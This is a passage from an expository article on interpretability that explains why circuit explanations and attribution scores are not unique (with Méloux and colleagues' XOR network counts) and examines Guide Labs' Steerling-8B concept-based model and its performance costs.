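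|---|---|---|---|
| Both nodes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | No | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour exactly. Preferring the smallest doesn't single one out, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. The last two columns show the outputs when we also intervene on single nodes. The real network outputs 1 in both cases, and only the circuit with both nodes does the same.

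The same redundancy affects attribution scores. When $X = 1$, switching off either node alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, although together they produce the entire output. Shapley values give each node one half.

More interventions can only narrow the set of circuits that fit perfectly, but we have to know which interventions to try. Suppose there are four copies of the input instead of two, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Five circuits match the network under every single-node intervention: the full set and each of the four sets of three. To rule out the sets of three, we have to set two nodes at once. For example, if $X = 0$ and we set both $A$ and $D$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit without $D$ outputs 0. A network with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs to test, and some redundancy may involve larger groups or appear only on certain inputs.

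Access to a network's internals therefore provides valuable evidence but doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence. In the two-node example, without interventions, the correct report is that either node is enough.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each of the network's possible circuits in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

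They also looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. A single neuron can often support more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible input pairs. It computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

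A second approach starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that implement it. Researchers test a match by intervention, replacing some internal values with those from another input and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and the network's neurons. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the network passed the test as an implementation of either one.

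In a larger set of experiments, they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for the second approach rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

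These totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different even if one only adds a connection that has no effect, and many interpretations may differ at only one neuron. But the two algorithms for XOR are conflicting accounts of how the network works, and Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network must have at least that many, since joining each one to all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network. This result gives no reason to expect that larger networks will have only one circuit, though it doesn't establish how many a language model has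 for a given task.

### Building the attribution into training

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs propose training a language model so that its attributions are well defined from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and differs from an ordinary language model in two main ways.

First, training replaces randomly chosen tokens with a mask token, and the model has to predict the originals. The mask token therefore becomes a familiar stand-in for a missing word. Training also tests the model's outputs on texts with gaps, so two accurate models can't respond to those texts in completely different ways. An ordinary model's accuracy on complete text doesn't constrain how it responds to texts with gaps.

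Using the mask as the baseline still leaves some freedom in the attributions. Madsen and colleagues calculate Integrated Gradients from the mask's embedding to the token's, and describe this as a path through states that occur in training. But training replaces whole tokens, so only the two ends of the path occur in it. This doesn't matter if the path changes one token at a time, because completeness then makes the score equal to $\alpha_i$, which depends only on the ends. If all the tokens change together, as in the usual form of Integrated Gradients, each token's share of the total depends on points between the ends, which don't occur in training.

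Second, the model splits its final internal state $h$ into three parts just before producing an output. The first is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000 that Madsen and colleagues built before training. The second is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learns itself, and the third is a residual. Since the output layer is linear, each logit is the sum of three contributions:

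$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y,$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the part from named concepts, $\hat{u}$ the part from unnamed ones, $\varepsilon$ the residual and $W_y$ the output layer's weights for token $y$.

This decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because they define the residual as $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The parts would therefore add up to $h$ whatever the concept vectors were. As with completeness, a correct total doesn't determine the shares. The rest of the training constrains them. The model has to predict which named concepts appear in each passage, penalties discourage the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information, and training sometimes drops the residual so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

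Concepts reportedly account for 87.6% of the base model's output, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts and ignores the signs of their contributions. If named concepts contribute +10, unnamed concepts −9 and the residual +1, the logit is 2 and half of it comes from the residual, but concepts account for 95% by this measure.

A concept's name can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader looking for gender bias would see only the label "sports".

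### What it costs and what can still vary

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven standard benchmarks, while six comparable open models averaged 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within about 10% of the others, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap was larger after they trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions. It then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five other models.

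These comparisons don't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their data, design and amount of training. To measure it more directly, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module and concluded that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. But their fitted curves don't reliably predict how large models perform. For ordinary next-word models, the curves predict that adding the module would lower the best achievable loss from 1.86 to 1.19, a large improvement. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper improvement with size in models that have the module partly to the smallest ones, in which the module made up about 89% of the parameters and hurt performance. They also tried removing the residual, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but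 kept it because performance dropped too much.

The design fixes the list of named concepts, the stand-in for a missing token and the formula for the scores. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that different training runs still produce different parameters, so the scores can differ. For instance, if "medicine" and "public health" usually appear together, one run might score the first much higher and another the second, as with correlated features in any other model. The unnamed concepts can vary even more, since no labels tie them to a particular meaning.

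Credit can also move between the named and unnamed parts when they carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues' measure of this overlap, where lower is better, fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during the second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions. A developer can influence the scores by choosing which concepts go into the library. If the library has no concept for ethnicity, no named concept will show that the model relies on ethnicity, and any such reliance will be credited to other named concepts, unnamed concepts or the residual.
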